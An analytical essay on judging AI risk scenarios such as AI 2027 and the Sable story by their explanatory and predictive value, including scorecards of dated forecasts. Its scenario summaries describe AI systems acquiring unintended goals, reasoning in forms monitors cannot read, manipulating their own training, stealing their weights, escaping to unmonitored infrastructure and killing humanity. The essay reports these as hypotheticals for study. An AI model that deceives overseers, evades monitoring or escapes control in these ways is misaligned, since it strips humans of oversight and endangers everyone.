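# How to judge AI risk scenarios: explanatory value and predictive accuracy

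## What AI risk scenarios are and why they rarely come true as written

An AI risk scenario is a story, with actors, steps and an outcome, about how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Misuse means that people deliberately do damage with AI, and misalignment means that AI systems pursue ends their makers did not intend. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through an economy or a political system, and can arise without any single person or machine behaving badly. Grey and Segerie add that most real cases would mix these causes.

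Almost nobody who writes such stories expects events to follow them closely. This seems odd at first, because the stories often contain dates, quantities and named institutions, and governments and researchers use them for planning. Three well-known examples show what the stories look like and how differently people build them.

### Three published scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of one system, Agent-2, and the race stays close. By March, Agent-3 writes code better than any human. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4,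 which does AI research better than any human. Because its training rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, Agent-4 ends up with its own goals. Researchers notice warning signs, someone leaks them to the press, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on. Agent-4 builds successors loyal to itself, AI systems come to run most of the economy, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the company slows a little, switches to a safer design and keeps control, but it needs some luck to do so, as co-author Eli Lifland agreed in episode *50* (2026) of the podcast AXRP.

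Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning makes it easier to pursue what people can measure than what they care about. The short post has no named company, dates or villain. In one example, automated law enforcement reduces complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. In another, corporations' pursuit of profit leads to manipulation and theft. People patch the measures for a while, until the whole system is too complicated for human reasoning to correct, and there may never be a day on which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The second half of the post describes a more acute danger. Training searches through many possible behaviours, and a system that seeks influence will score well because scoring well is a good way to get influence. Such systems stay useful and appear harmless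 until a shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, leaves people unable to recover if many automated systems fail at once, at which point the systems stop cooperating.

The story of Sable takes up the middle of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 processors to work on hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. During the run, Sable starts thinking in a form that Galvanic's monitors cannot read. It works out that it could achieve more without its constraints, and it shapes its answers so that the next round of training plants its plan in every later copy. The copies steal Sable's weights, set up an unmonitored base and spend months gathering money, influence and access to laboratories. Sable then designs a virus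 that leaves its victims with cancers that only AI-designed treatments can hold off. Robots take over the jobs of the dead. Later, Sable learns to redesign itself, becomes a superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at every mental task) and wipes out humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect of what it builds.

These stories mix several kinds of claim. "OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027" has the form of a forecast, a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that can be checked against events. Christiano's post has hardly any forecasts and consists mostly of conditional claims about what follows if certain conditions hold. One is that if police systems learn from complaint numbers and grow more capable than their overseers, they will cut the numbers by whatever means works. A conditional claim can be sound even if its conditions never hold.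 Both kinds of claim rest on a mechanism, meaning the parts, incentives and interactions that are said to produce the outcome. In *AI 2027*, the mechanism is roughly a race that punishes delay, combined with a training process that cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest.

### Why a long story is improbable

Scenario writers acknowledge that their stories are unlikely to come true exactly as written. Christiano writes in his post that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the book's story, *One Extinction Scenario*, "isn't a prediction", and that a handful of individually plausible choices is enough to make any one path very unlikely. *AI 2027*, the most ambitious of the three, states predictive accuracy as its goal but still presents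 itself as one of many possible futures.

The arithmetic is simple. Let a story have twenty steps, A₁ to A₂₀. The probability that all of them happen is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₂₀ given A₁ to A₁₉).

Each factor is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent. If each of 20 steps has a 90 percent chance, the whole story has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. At 80 percent per step, it is about 1 percent. At 90 percent per step, a story with seven or more steps is more likely to be false than true.

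Real scenarios have many more than twenty steps, and some of those steps are unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team made itself name a specific set of goals for its AI systems, although it gave that guess a probability of maybe 10 or 20 percent. If a scenario combines one step like that with nineteen steps at 90 percent each, the probability of the whole scenario drops to between 1 and 3 percent.

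An author cannot avoid this problem by choosing the likeliest event every time. Lifland gave the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. The best guess for any one month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of going five years without a strange event is only about 16 percent. A story made entirely of best guesses would therefore be too tame, and wrong about five times in six. Lifland thought the team's scenario was probably too tame and might have been better with more strange events, though they would have given critics an easy target.

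In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the scenario's darker ending by multiplying probabilities. He asked readers to suppose that this ending needs eight independent conditions, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of all eight being met is then about 4 in 100 billion, which he called indistinguishable from zero.

That number is so small mainly because Marcus assumed, for simplicity as he said, that the eight conditions are independent. If they tended to come true together, each could still have a 5 percent probability, and the joint probability could be as high as 5 percent, more than a billion times Marcus's figure. They probably are related, at least in part. If the first seven conditions had come true, AI progress would be very fast and institutions would be coping badly, so the eighth would no longer seem so unlikely. Still, Marcus's modest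 conclusion that the exact story is very unlikely to happen doesn't depend on independence, and the story's authors would agree with it.

### Why a family of stories can still be likely

The objection that a detailed scenario is improbable counts equally against optimistic scenarios. A twenty-step story in which AI development goes smoothly until 2035, with the companies, laws and inventions filled in, also has a tiny probability. Whatever does happen, a full account of it would have looked extremely unlikely in advance.

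So the useful quantity is usually the probability of a scenario family, which means all the stories that share one mechanism and one kind of outcome but differ in detail. If the variants V₁ to Vₙ exclude one another and between them cover the family F, then

P(F) = P(V₁) + P(V₂) + … + P(Vₙ).

The steps within a story multiply, but the stories within a family add.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that some company trains a capable AI system with goals nobody intended, and, if it does, a 60 percent chance that the system gets a copy of itself out of the company and keeps it running. The family of scenarios in which a misaligned system escapes then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. A writer has to choose one way for it to happen. Suppose there are three ways out (a spy inside the company, a hacked server, data hidden in an ordinary file transfer),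 four ways to get computing power (stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail, diverted machines) and five possible years. If each escape uses exactly one of each, and all the combinations are equally likely, there are 60 variants, and the one the writer picks has a 0.5 percent chance of coming true, even though the family as a whole has a 30 percent chance.

The family's total probability, 30 percent here, cannot exceed the probability of the conditions that every variant shares. Thinking up sixty more variants would only divide the same 30 percent among more of them. Catching every spy would lower the total by ten points if the system had no other way out, and by nothing if it hacked a server instead. But if better training cut the chance of unintended goals from 50 percent to 5, the total would fall to 3 percent, however many routes out remained.

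The careers charity 80,000 Hours retold the book's Sable story, with changes, in a video for its channel AI in Context. A companion document, *Differences between the Sable scenario…*, lists what changed. In the book, Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 processors that reasons in long strings of numbers and manipulates its own future training from inside. In the video, it is many separate copies that reason in ordinary text and retrain themselves directly. The producers made some of these changes to keep the video short and others to stay closer to existing AI systems, to show that the danger might not need a new kind of architecture. If they are right, the video's version adds some probability to this family of scenarios, and a reader who finds the book's engineering far-fetched has less reason to dismiss the outcome.

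Authors also choose which scenario from a family to write up for reasons that have little to do with likelihood. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They considered it entirely plausible that Sable would reach superintelligence almost at once, but thought readers would find a story that fast harder to believe.

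This helps explain the claim that a scenario's ending is easier to predict than the path to it, which can otherwise sound like an evasion. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending of their story. They compare this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where one can predict who will lose without predicting Stockfish's moves. Lifland makes a similar claim about the bioweapon in *AI 2027*. He holds that the result is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything, and that the weapon is one guess about the means.

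The claim has the right logical form, but the chess comparison assumes what is hardest to show, that the opponent is far stronger and is playing to win. Every variant depends on these two conditions, so the combined probability of the variants can't exceed the probability that both conditions hold. Marcus's argument is stronger when he questions these conditions. He complains that *AI 2027* never explains how its later AI systems get built, and he doubts that training a model to follow instructions gives it drives of its own. If he were right about either, every variant would be less likely, and he wouldn't need to multiply 5 percent probabilities together.

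### Wrong in the details, in the timing or in the mechanism

A published scenario will almost certainly turn out wrong somewhere, so it matters which parts are wrong. An error in a detail leaves the rest of the story intact. For example, Galvanic sets Sable to work on the Riemann hypothesis, but the later plot would not have to change if a real company gave its model another famous problem. The later systems in *AI 2027* think in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people cannot read. The scenario adds that if this technique fails to arrive, something else might play the same role in the story, such as an artificial language, or English reasoning that companies have trained to look nice.

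Errors of timing are common, and one was expected in *AI 2027*. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were later. *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), by co-author Scott Alexander, described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four out of five of the futures the team had in mind. By the group's own estimate in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events have since moved at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. Dates can also change without affecting the rest of a scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the account of what automated coding would lead to did not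 have to change.

A timing error can matter, though. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within a year, and the authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. If it took five years, the committee would have time to test Agent-4 properly, and the pressure that drives the plot might be gone.

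An error in the mechanism is more serious than an error in a detail because it undermines every scenario that relies on that mechanism. *AI 2027* identifies one place where such an error could occur. It says that if the AI systems that first automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The mechanism therefore includes the claim that people cannot follow what the AI systems are thinking, although the invention of neuralese is a detail.

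It can be hard to tell whether a failed prediction was mistimed or badly reasoned. Alexander lists some misses in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). The scenario predicted American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beating humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so these were clearly errors of timing. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which had not appeared by the spring of 2025. The missed date alone does not show whether the rise was only late or the reasons for expecting it were bad.

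A reader who asks only whether a scenario came true will mark down nearly all of them, careful or careless, and learn very little about AI. Readers need a test other than whether a scenario came true exactly as written.

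## Deciding what a scenario is for before judging it

The right test of a scenario depends on its purpose. People use AI risk scenarios for at least four purposes, and a scenario can serve one well and another badly.

| Purpose | Question to ask | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | Did it happen, and when? | The dated events do not occur, or occur far less often than the author's probabilities implied |
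| Explaining | Does the mechanism hold? | The conditions are met and the outcome does not follow |
| Stress testing | Does it expose weaknesses in a plan? | The plan has a serious weakness and the story is too mild to reveal it |
| Communicating | Do readers understand the issue better? | Readers come away alarmed or reassured but cannot say what causes the danger |

In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. As a forecast, this episode fails if that month passes without a theft. In the story's explanation, the theft matters because it keeps the race close, so any other event with that effect would serve as well. A company's security staff could also use the episode as a stress test, an exercise that tests how an institution or plan would fare under a hypothetical shock. It would be useful to them if they found that they could not have detected the theft. The episode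 succeeds as communication if it helps a reader understand why a file of numbers is worth stealing.

A change that serves one purpose of a scenario can undermine another. Yudkowsky and Soares slowed down Sable's rise to make it easier to believe, which makes sense for teaching but would be a strange choice in a forecast.

### Whether a good explanation must also predict

Four tests may seem like too many. If a scenario really explains how a catastrophe would come about, surely it should also help people predict one. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated explanation and prediction as having the same logical form. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), set out that form as an argument:

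C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
Therefore E (the event)

One of Hempel's examples comes from John Dewey, who was washing dishes when he noticed soap bubbles swell out from under some upturned glasses and then shrink back. The glasses had just come out of hot suds and had trapped cool air over a soapy plate. By the laws of heat and gases, the trapped air expands as the glass warms it and contracts as the glass cools. Together, these facts and laws imply that the bubbles were to be expected. Anyone who knew them beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the bubbles.

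This means an explanation can be tested on new cases. Galileo's pupil Torricelli proposed that a pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet because the weight of the surrounding air is what pushes the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury about 1/14 as high, or a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli tried it and found that it did. A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury column up a mountain, where there is less air overhead, and the column got shorter, as the explanation implied.

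Michael Scriven's counterexample in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) is about animals in a dry region that suddenly floods. Those that happen to be able to swim survive, and that ability explains why. But nobody could have predicted their survival without predicting the flood, which biologists have no way of doing.

A defender of Hempel can answer that anyone who had known about the flood would have expected the swimmers to survive. Hempel called explanations *potentially* predictive, and noted that even astronomers need premises about the future, such as that no unexpected comet will hit Mars before the date of their forecast. So both sides agree that "if it floods, the swimmers will probably survive" was a sound prediction. They disagree about how much it matters that nobody could predict whether it would flood.

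The purpose of an AI scenario matters a great deal when we judge it. The conditional claims in Christiano's *What failure looks like* could all be right without helping a reader predict whether the conditions will hold, or in which decade.

Prediction without explanation is common too. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm, but it does not cause the storm. Explanations can also be accepted without successful predictions. In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland finds that scientists who study particular past events rarely reject a hypothesis because a prediction failed, and often accept one that has no successful predictions behind it. This supports judging explanation and prediction separately, but it gives scenario writers limited support, because a geologist can check an explanation of a past event against the traces it left, while a takeover in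 2030 has left no traces to check.

### Why a false model can predict better than the true one

Even a correct account of the causes can be a poor forecasting tool. The statistician Galit Shmueli makes this point with some algebra, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). Suppose someone fits a model to a sample of data and uses it to predict a new observation. The expected squared error is

error = noise + bias² + variance.

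Noise is the scatter that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form. Variance is the error from estimating the model's numbers from a limited sample, and it tends to grow as the model gets more complicated. A researcher testing a theory mainly wants to keep bias low, because bias means the model misdescribes the causes. A forecaster wants the smallest total error, whatever its source.

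In an invented example, noise adds 10 to every model's prediction error. The true model has no bias, but it has many quantities to estimate, so it has a variance of 9 and a total error of 19. A cruder model that leaves out some real causes is false but predicts better, with a squared bias of 3, a variance of 2 and a total error of 15.

The formula does not carry over directly, because nobody fits a scenario to a sample, but AI forecasters face a similar trade-off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews models that estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. One kind of model estimates when AI developers will be able to afford as much computing power as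 the human brain has. It includes an explicit causal explanation, but modest changes to one uncertain estimate can move the predicted date by decades. Other forecasters simply extend a trend. The length of task that AI agents can complete in half of their attempts doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but the trend does not explain why. Extending it may be the better way to predict what agents will do next year, but it is much less useful for working out what would speed up or slow down their progress.

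So it would be a mistake to mark down a scenario's mechanism because a trend line predicted the dates better, or to trust its dates because the mechanism is convincing. Shmueli still wants explanatory models tested on their predictions, to check how far a theory is from reality.

### Judging a model by the job it has to do

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker generalises this into a view about all models. Many scientific models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so it makes little sense to ask whether such a model is true as a whole. Parker proposes asking whether it is adequate for a purpose, which means that people who use it in a given way are very likely to achieve that purpose.

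On this view, the user, the method and the circumstances matter as well as the model's resemblance to the world. A set of equations can be very accurate and still explain nothing to its users because they cannot find the explanation among the terms. More realism would not help them and might make the explanation even harder to find. The same could easily happen with a scenario. Another forty pages on chip supply might improve the forecast but make the scenario too hard for a minister to follow.

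Climate scientists already judge models by what they are used for. According to the conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models in a recent international collection less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other quantities.

Parker's most useful example for judging AI scenarios is a computer model of the Rhine delta, which Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Netherlands up to 2100. They ran it under several possible climates, at most one of which will occur, so they could not test it by waiting. Instead, they checked whether it matched past years, for example whether it put lake levels on the correct side of the point at which serious damage begins. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked experts whether the resulting drop in flood damage looked plausible.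 The model also had to run fast enough for people to try many policies within a five-year programme. These checks do not show that the delta will flood in 2060, but comparing policies does not require such a forecast.

Haasnoot and colleagues knew what their model was for before they decided what would count as good enough. The same order applies to AI scenarios, even though there is rarely anything as solid as past lake levels to check them against.

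### What planners and forum writers want from AI scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise government planners to use AGI forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios. They compare this to defence planning, where a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 calls for a thorough plan even if officials think it unlikely. Defence planners don't wait to agree on a probability before they start. They look for contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, especially ones for which nobody has prepared. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance also doesn't tell an official whether any available policy would change that chance.

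But the RAND report still treats prediction as worthwhile. It rates growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, and particular arrival dates as weak ones. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how often forecasts of AGI have been right, which could not be known because AGI had not arrived. The report is a synthesis and contains no new test of any forecasting method. Language models drafted most of it under the direction of researchers, who checked it.

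The defence analogy does not entirely remove the need to judge probability, because planners still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on. Sarma and colleagues warn that pointing to catastrophic possibilities can justify almost any precaution. Dates also matter. The report concedes that many of its recommended preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines, even though it treats the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as having little operational consequence. A training programme that takes three years could be ready for AGI in 2030 but too late for AGI in 2027.

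On AI safety researchers' forums, defenders of scenario writing have a different use in mind, which is that writing out a specific story can show people that they missed an important consideration or assumed something implausible. For example, someone who believes that power could pass from humans to AI systems quickly and without a violent takeover could be asked to write down how that would happen, month by month. They may find that the steps don't fit together, or they may produce a story that changes a critic's mind. Either way, they and the critic learn where they disagree.

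Trying to write a story based on an explanation is a way to test it that takes fairly little effort. The test can mislead, because failing to think of a story may only show a lack of imagination. It also doesn't settle technical disputes, such as whether AI systems could improve themselves very rapidly on a fixed stock of chips, because people on both sides can write a coherent story.

Another defence in the same discussions is that work like *AI 2027* is valuable largely as communication. On this account, the authors have in mind a wide range of possible futures with many unknowns. Most people cannot do much with an abstract description of that range, so the authors write up one future from it. The details make the story concrete, and nobody needs to expect them to be correct.

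The evidence that concrete scenarios help explain AI risk comes mostly from people who have tried to explain it to outsiders and report that outsiders ask for a concrete story. That is believable, but a reader who sees one scenario learns little about the range of possible outcomes. Scott Alexander called *AI 2027* an "80th percentile fast scenario", which helps readers see how unusual it is, at least in speed. Critics on the forums doubt that the detail is worth the effort. They think that the field is close to the limits of what anyone can know, and that some of that effort should go into meeting policymakers and preparing plans for a sudden change in political will.

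The communication defence also does not fit well with *AI 2027*, which states predictive accuracy as its goal. Readers who excuse the details as teaching aids are judging the scenario by a different purpose.

### When the purpose changes after the results come in

The most serious objection to judging scenarios by purpose is that it can let an author explain away failed predictions. Suppose a scenario contains ten dated events and four happen on time. The author can present those four as successful forecasts and the other six as illustrative detail. If the author is free to do this, no result could count against the scenario, and its successes mean very little.

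An author whose predicted catastrophe doesn't happen can also say that the scenario was a warning and that it worked. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can influence the events they describe. Moore's Law, for example, began as an observation about progress in chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet. Similarly, a frightening scenario might lead people to prevent what it describes. The claim that a warning worked will sometimes be true, but the author should give some evidence that somebody read the warning and did something differently.

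Parker's own advice can seem to permit this kind of retreat. Parker responds to the worry that nobody can tell whether climate models are adequate for precise long-term prediction by suggesting a related purpose that is easier to achieve, such as showing that some change is possible. Choosing an easier purpose is honest before the results are in, but doing so afterwards can hide a failure. In either case, the author should accept that a scenario showing only that something is possible gives nobody a reason to be ready by 2027.

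The natural reply to the objection is that authors should state the purpose of each part of a scenario beforehand. Engineers sometimes do this with computer models. Parker describes tests of single components in which they set the requirement before the test, such as that a result must fall within 5 percent of the measured value. Some institutions label the whole exercise. The Federal Reserve marks its hypothetical shocks for banks as "not a forecast", and the UK government declined to assign likelihoods to its AI scenarios. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the ending of their story but not the path to it. A more detailed statement for *AI 2027* might label the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027 as a forecast with a stated probability, the effect of the race on safety decisions as an explanation, and the name OpenBrain as decoration.

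Declaring the purpose of each claim in advance stops authors from relabeling it later, but they can still protect themselves from being wrong by marking nearly everything as illustration. The remedy is to give no credit when an event marked as illustration happens. If a scenario describes ten events, three of them marked as forecasts, and one of those three comes true, the score is one out of three, however many of the other seven also happen.

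Authors may also be tempted to mark parts of a scenario as explanation to protect them from criticism. Shmueli notes that explanatory models are harder to contradict than predictive ones, and this is especially true when a mechanism is expected to start working at some unspecified later time. Torricelli's explanation of the pump could be tested because it implied a particular height of mercury that he could measure. An author who marks part of a scenario as explanation should likewise name something that would count against it, preferably something observable before the catastrophe.

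A scenario's parts also depend on one another, so labels cannot fully separate them. If automated AI research arrived late because AI systems speed up research much less than the story requires, that would count against the explanation as well as the date.

Scenario writers also cannot control how readers use their work. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it. The people who write scenarios are likewise separate from those who use them. Writers cannot list every purpose in advance, and a planner may never read the purpose they stated.

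Users of a scenario, like its authors, have to declare a purpose and say which parts of the story they are relying on. A ministry that uses *AI 2027* to set the year by which it needs a team of AI evaluators is using the dates as forecasts and has to judge them as forecasts, whatever the authors called them. If the ministry is only running an exercise to find out whom its officials would call after a leak from an AI company, it could change every date in the story and still run the same exercise.

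## Scoring the dated claims in a scenario

When an author marks part of a scenario as a forecast, readers can grade that part once its date has passed. The AI Futures Project did this with its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), where Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the part of the story set in 2025 with what happened that year.

### Turning a story into claims that events can settle

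Claims that contain a number and a date are the easiest to score. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI system would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. The best score was 74.5 percent, so the prediction failed.

Most of the story is harder to grade. In the scenario, the AI systems of 2025 "function more like employees", taking instructions through Slack or Teams and changing code on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this fairly accurate because use of Anthropic's coding agent had grown more than tenfold in three months, though they didn't think people were using agents much in Slack or Teams. A less generous grader could mark the prediction half wrong on the same evidence.

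Claims about fictional companies are also difficult to score. Comparing OpenBrain's revenue with OpenAI's was sensible, but a grader who can pick whichever real company fits best gives the scenario several chances to be right. Naming the company beforehand would be safer.

Exceptions stated in footnotes also affect how a prediction is graded. The scenario predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself MechaHitler. A footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not deliberately provoke, and users had partly provoked Grok, so Lifland and Kokotajlo left the grade open. One long passage, on how companies train models to follow a written list of rules, deserves no credit as a forecast because, as they acknowledged, it was already true when they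 published it.

A claim that looks precise can turn out to be vague when someone tries to score it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found the result more ambiguous when scoring it.

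### Measuring the pace of events

Lifland and Kokotajlo were less interested in counting hits than in how fast the world was moving through their story. The AI Futures Project describes the method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate their speed relative to the story.
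4. Make the forecast faster or slower to match.

The speed in step 3 is a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that events are keeping up with the story, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. To turn the multiplier into a new date, one stretches the time since publication:

new date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 (2025.25). In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Its authors' headline estimate was that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the period would begin in late 2027 (2025.25 + 1.75/0.65) and end in mid-2029 (2025.25 + 2.75/0.65). They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved their dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

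The individual results varied a good deal.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

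The SWE-bench miss is worse than it looks in the table, because the best score was already 72 percent when the scenario was written. The forecast implied a rise of 13 points, and the actual rise was 2.5.

The 65 percent also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Taken individually, the predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Suppose, for illustration, that those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at half pace. The average over predictions would be 73 percent and the average over categories 60. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem right to have preferred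 the category average, which was also less flattering to them. They chose it because they were much less sure what AI systems would be able to do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power companies would have.

A critic at Second Thoughts thought the headline was still too generous, because AI's speed-up of AI research, which drives the plot, had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. The AI Futures Project replied that this grade was arguably too harsh, because the team had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story.

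The score for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of coding task that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. This measure was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve shown to the public in 2025, but that curve contained an error and did not represent the scenario's model. Growth was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027.

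Both figures use the same data, and only the prediction has changed. The 0.66 is the better measure of how well the authors informed the public, because it is based on the curve people saw. The 1.04 is more useful for deciding whether the model itself is on schedule. The authors published both figures. If they had published only the corrected one, readers could not have seen that a late prediction had become an early one.

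A single multiplier also assumes that events are unfolding as the scenario describes, only faster or slower. If one predicted development happens early and another never happens, their average pace describes neither. Step 3 is meant to catch this, but it relies on the authors' own judgement of what counts as "roughly on track".

### The record to December 2026

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75 percent of the predicted pace, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. These figures are not strictly comparable with February's. For the August grading, the project removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing figures. This excluded the SWE-bench miss and some of the better results on computing power. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating current speed, but a score of the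 whole scenario should include every prediction.

The August review also found a larger miss. In "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes acquiring chips a high priority. The team saw no sign that this had happened. This miss matters more than a late benchmark score because the race with China is part of why OpenBrain hurries.

The authors' forecasts have changed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline, reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coders had moved later, to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. By August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the medians for a slightly easier milestone, the "Automated Coder", were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. An AI system reaches this milestone when the leading company would rather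 lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means a system good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The main reason for the forecast was a METR estimate that puts AI's acceleration of AI progress five months ahead of the scenario, if the estimate is correct. Even the most aggressive version of the team's August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. By METR's estimate, the 2025 scenario was closer on this point than a much more elaborate model that the same people built later.

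Others changed their minds in the same weeks. Paul Christiano's 2019 post contained no dates, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports that he now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz's round-up, *Quickly, There's No Time*, also has a section on the many sceptics.

We may never be able to score the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, but they also urge companies to do that. If companies pause, the assumption no longer holds and the forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

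### Scorecards by outsiders

Authors who grade their own predictions have an interest in the result, so independent grades are useful. An early one, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as only about a month behind. But the scenario was about five months old at the end of August, so five months of predicted progress had taken six. That is about 83 percent of the predicted pace, and at that pace an event predicted for five years out would happen a year late.

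The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 predictions. An AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the AI 2027 team described it on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. AI agents gather the evidence, and the consultant approves each change of status. The tally was 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The first three groups total 27, which is 51 percent of all 53 predictions and 87 percent of the 31 that remain after excluding the last two groups. Confirmed predictions alone are 26 percent of the 53. All three percentages are correct, but anyone who quotes one should say what it is a percentage of.

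The tracker's author also noticed that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own, about a year before Agent-2 does something similar in the story. This counts as an early success for the hacking prediction. But if systems less capable than Agent-2 can already do this, the story overestimated how much general ability hacking requires.

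*How did Leo do*, an evaluation from March 2026, similarly scored *Situational Awareness*, the essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The evaluation identified revenue as his clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time of the evaluation was $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not that bad.

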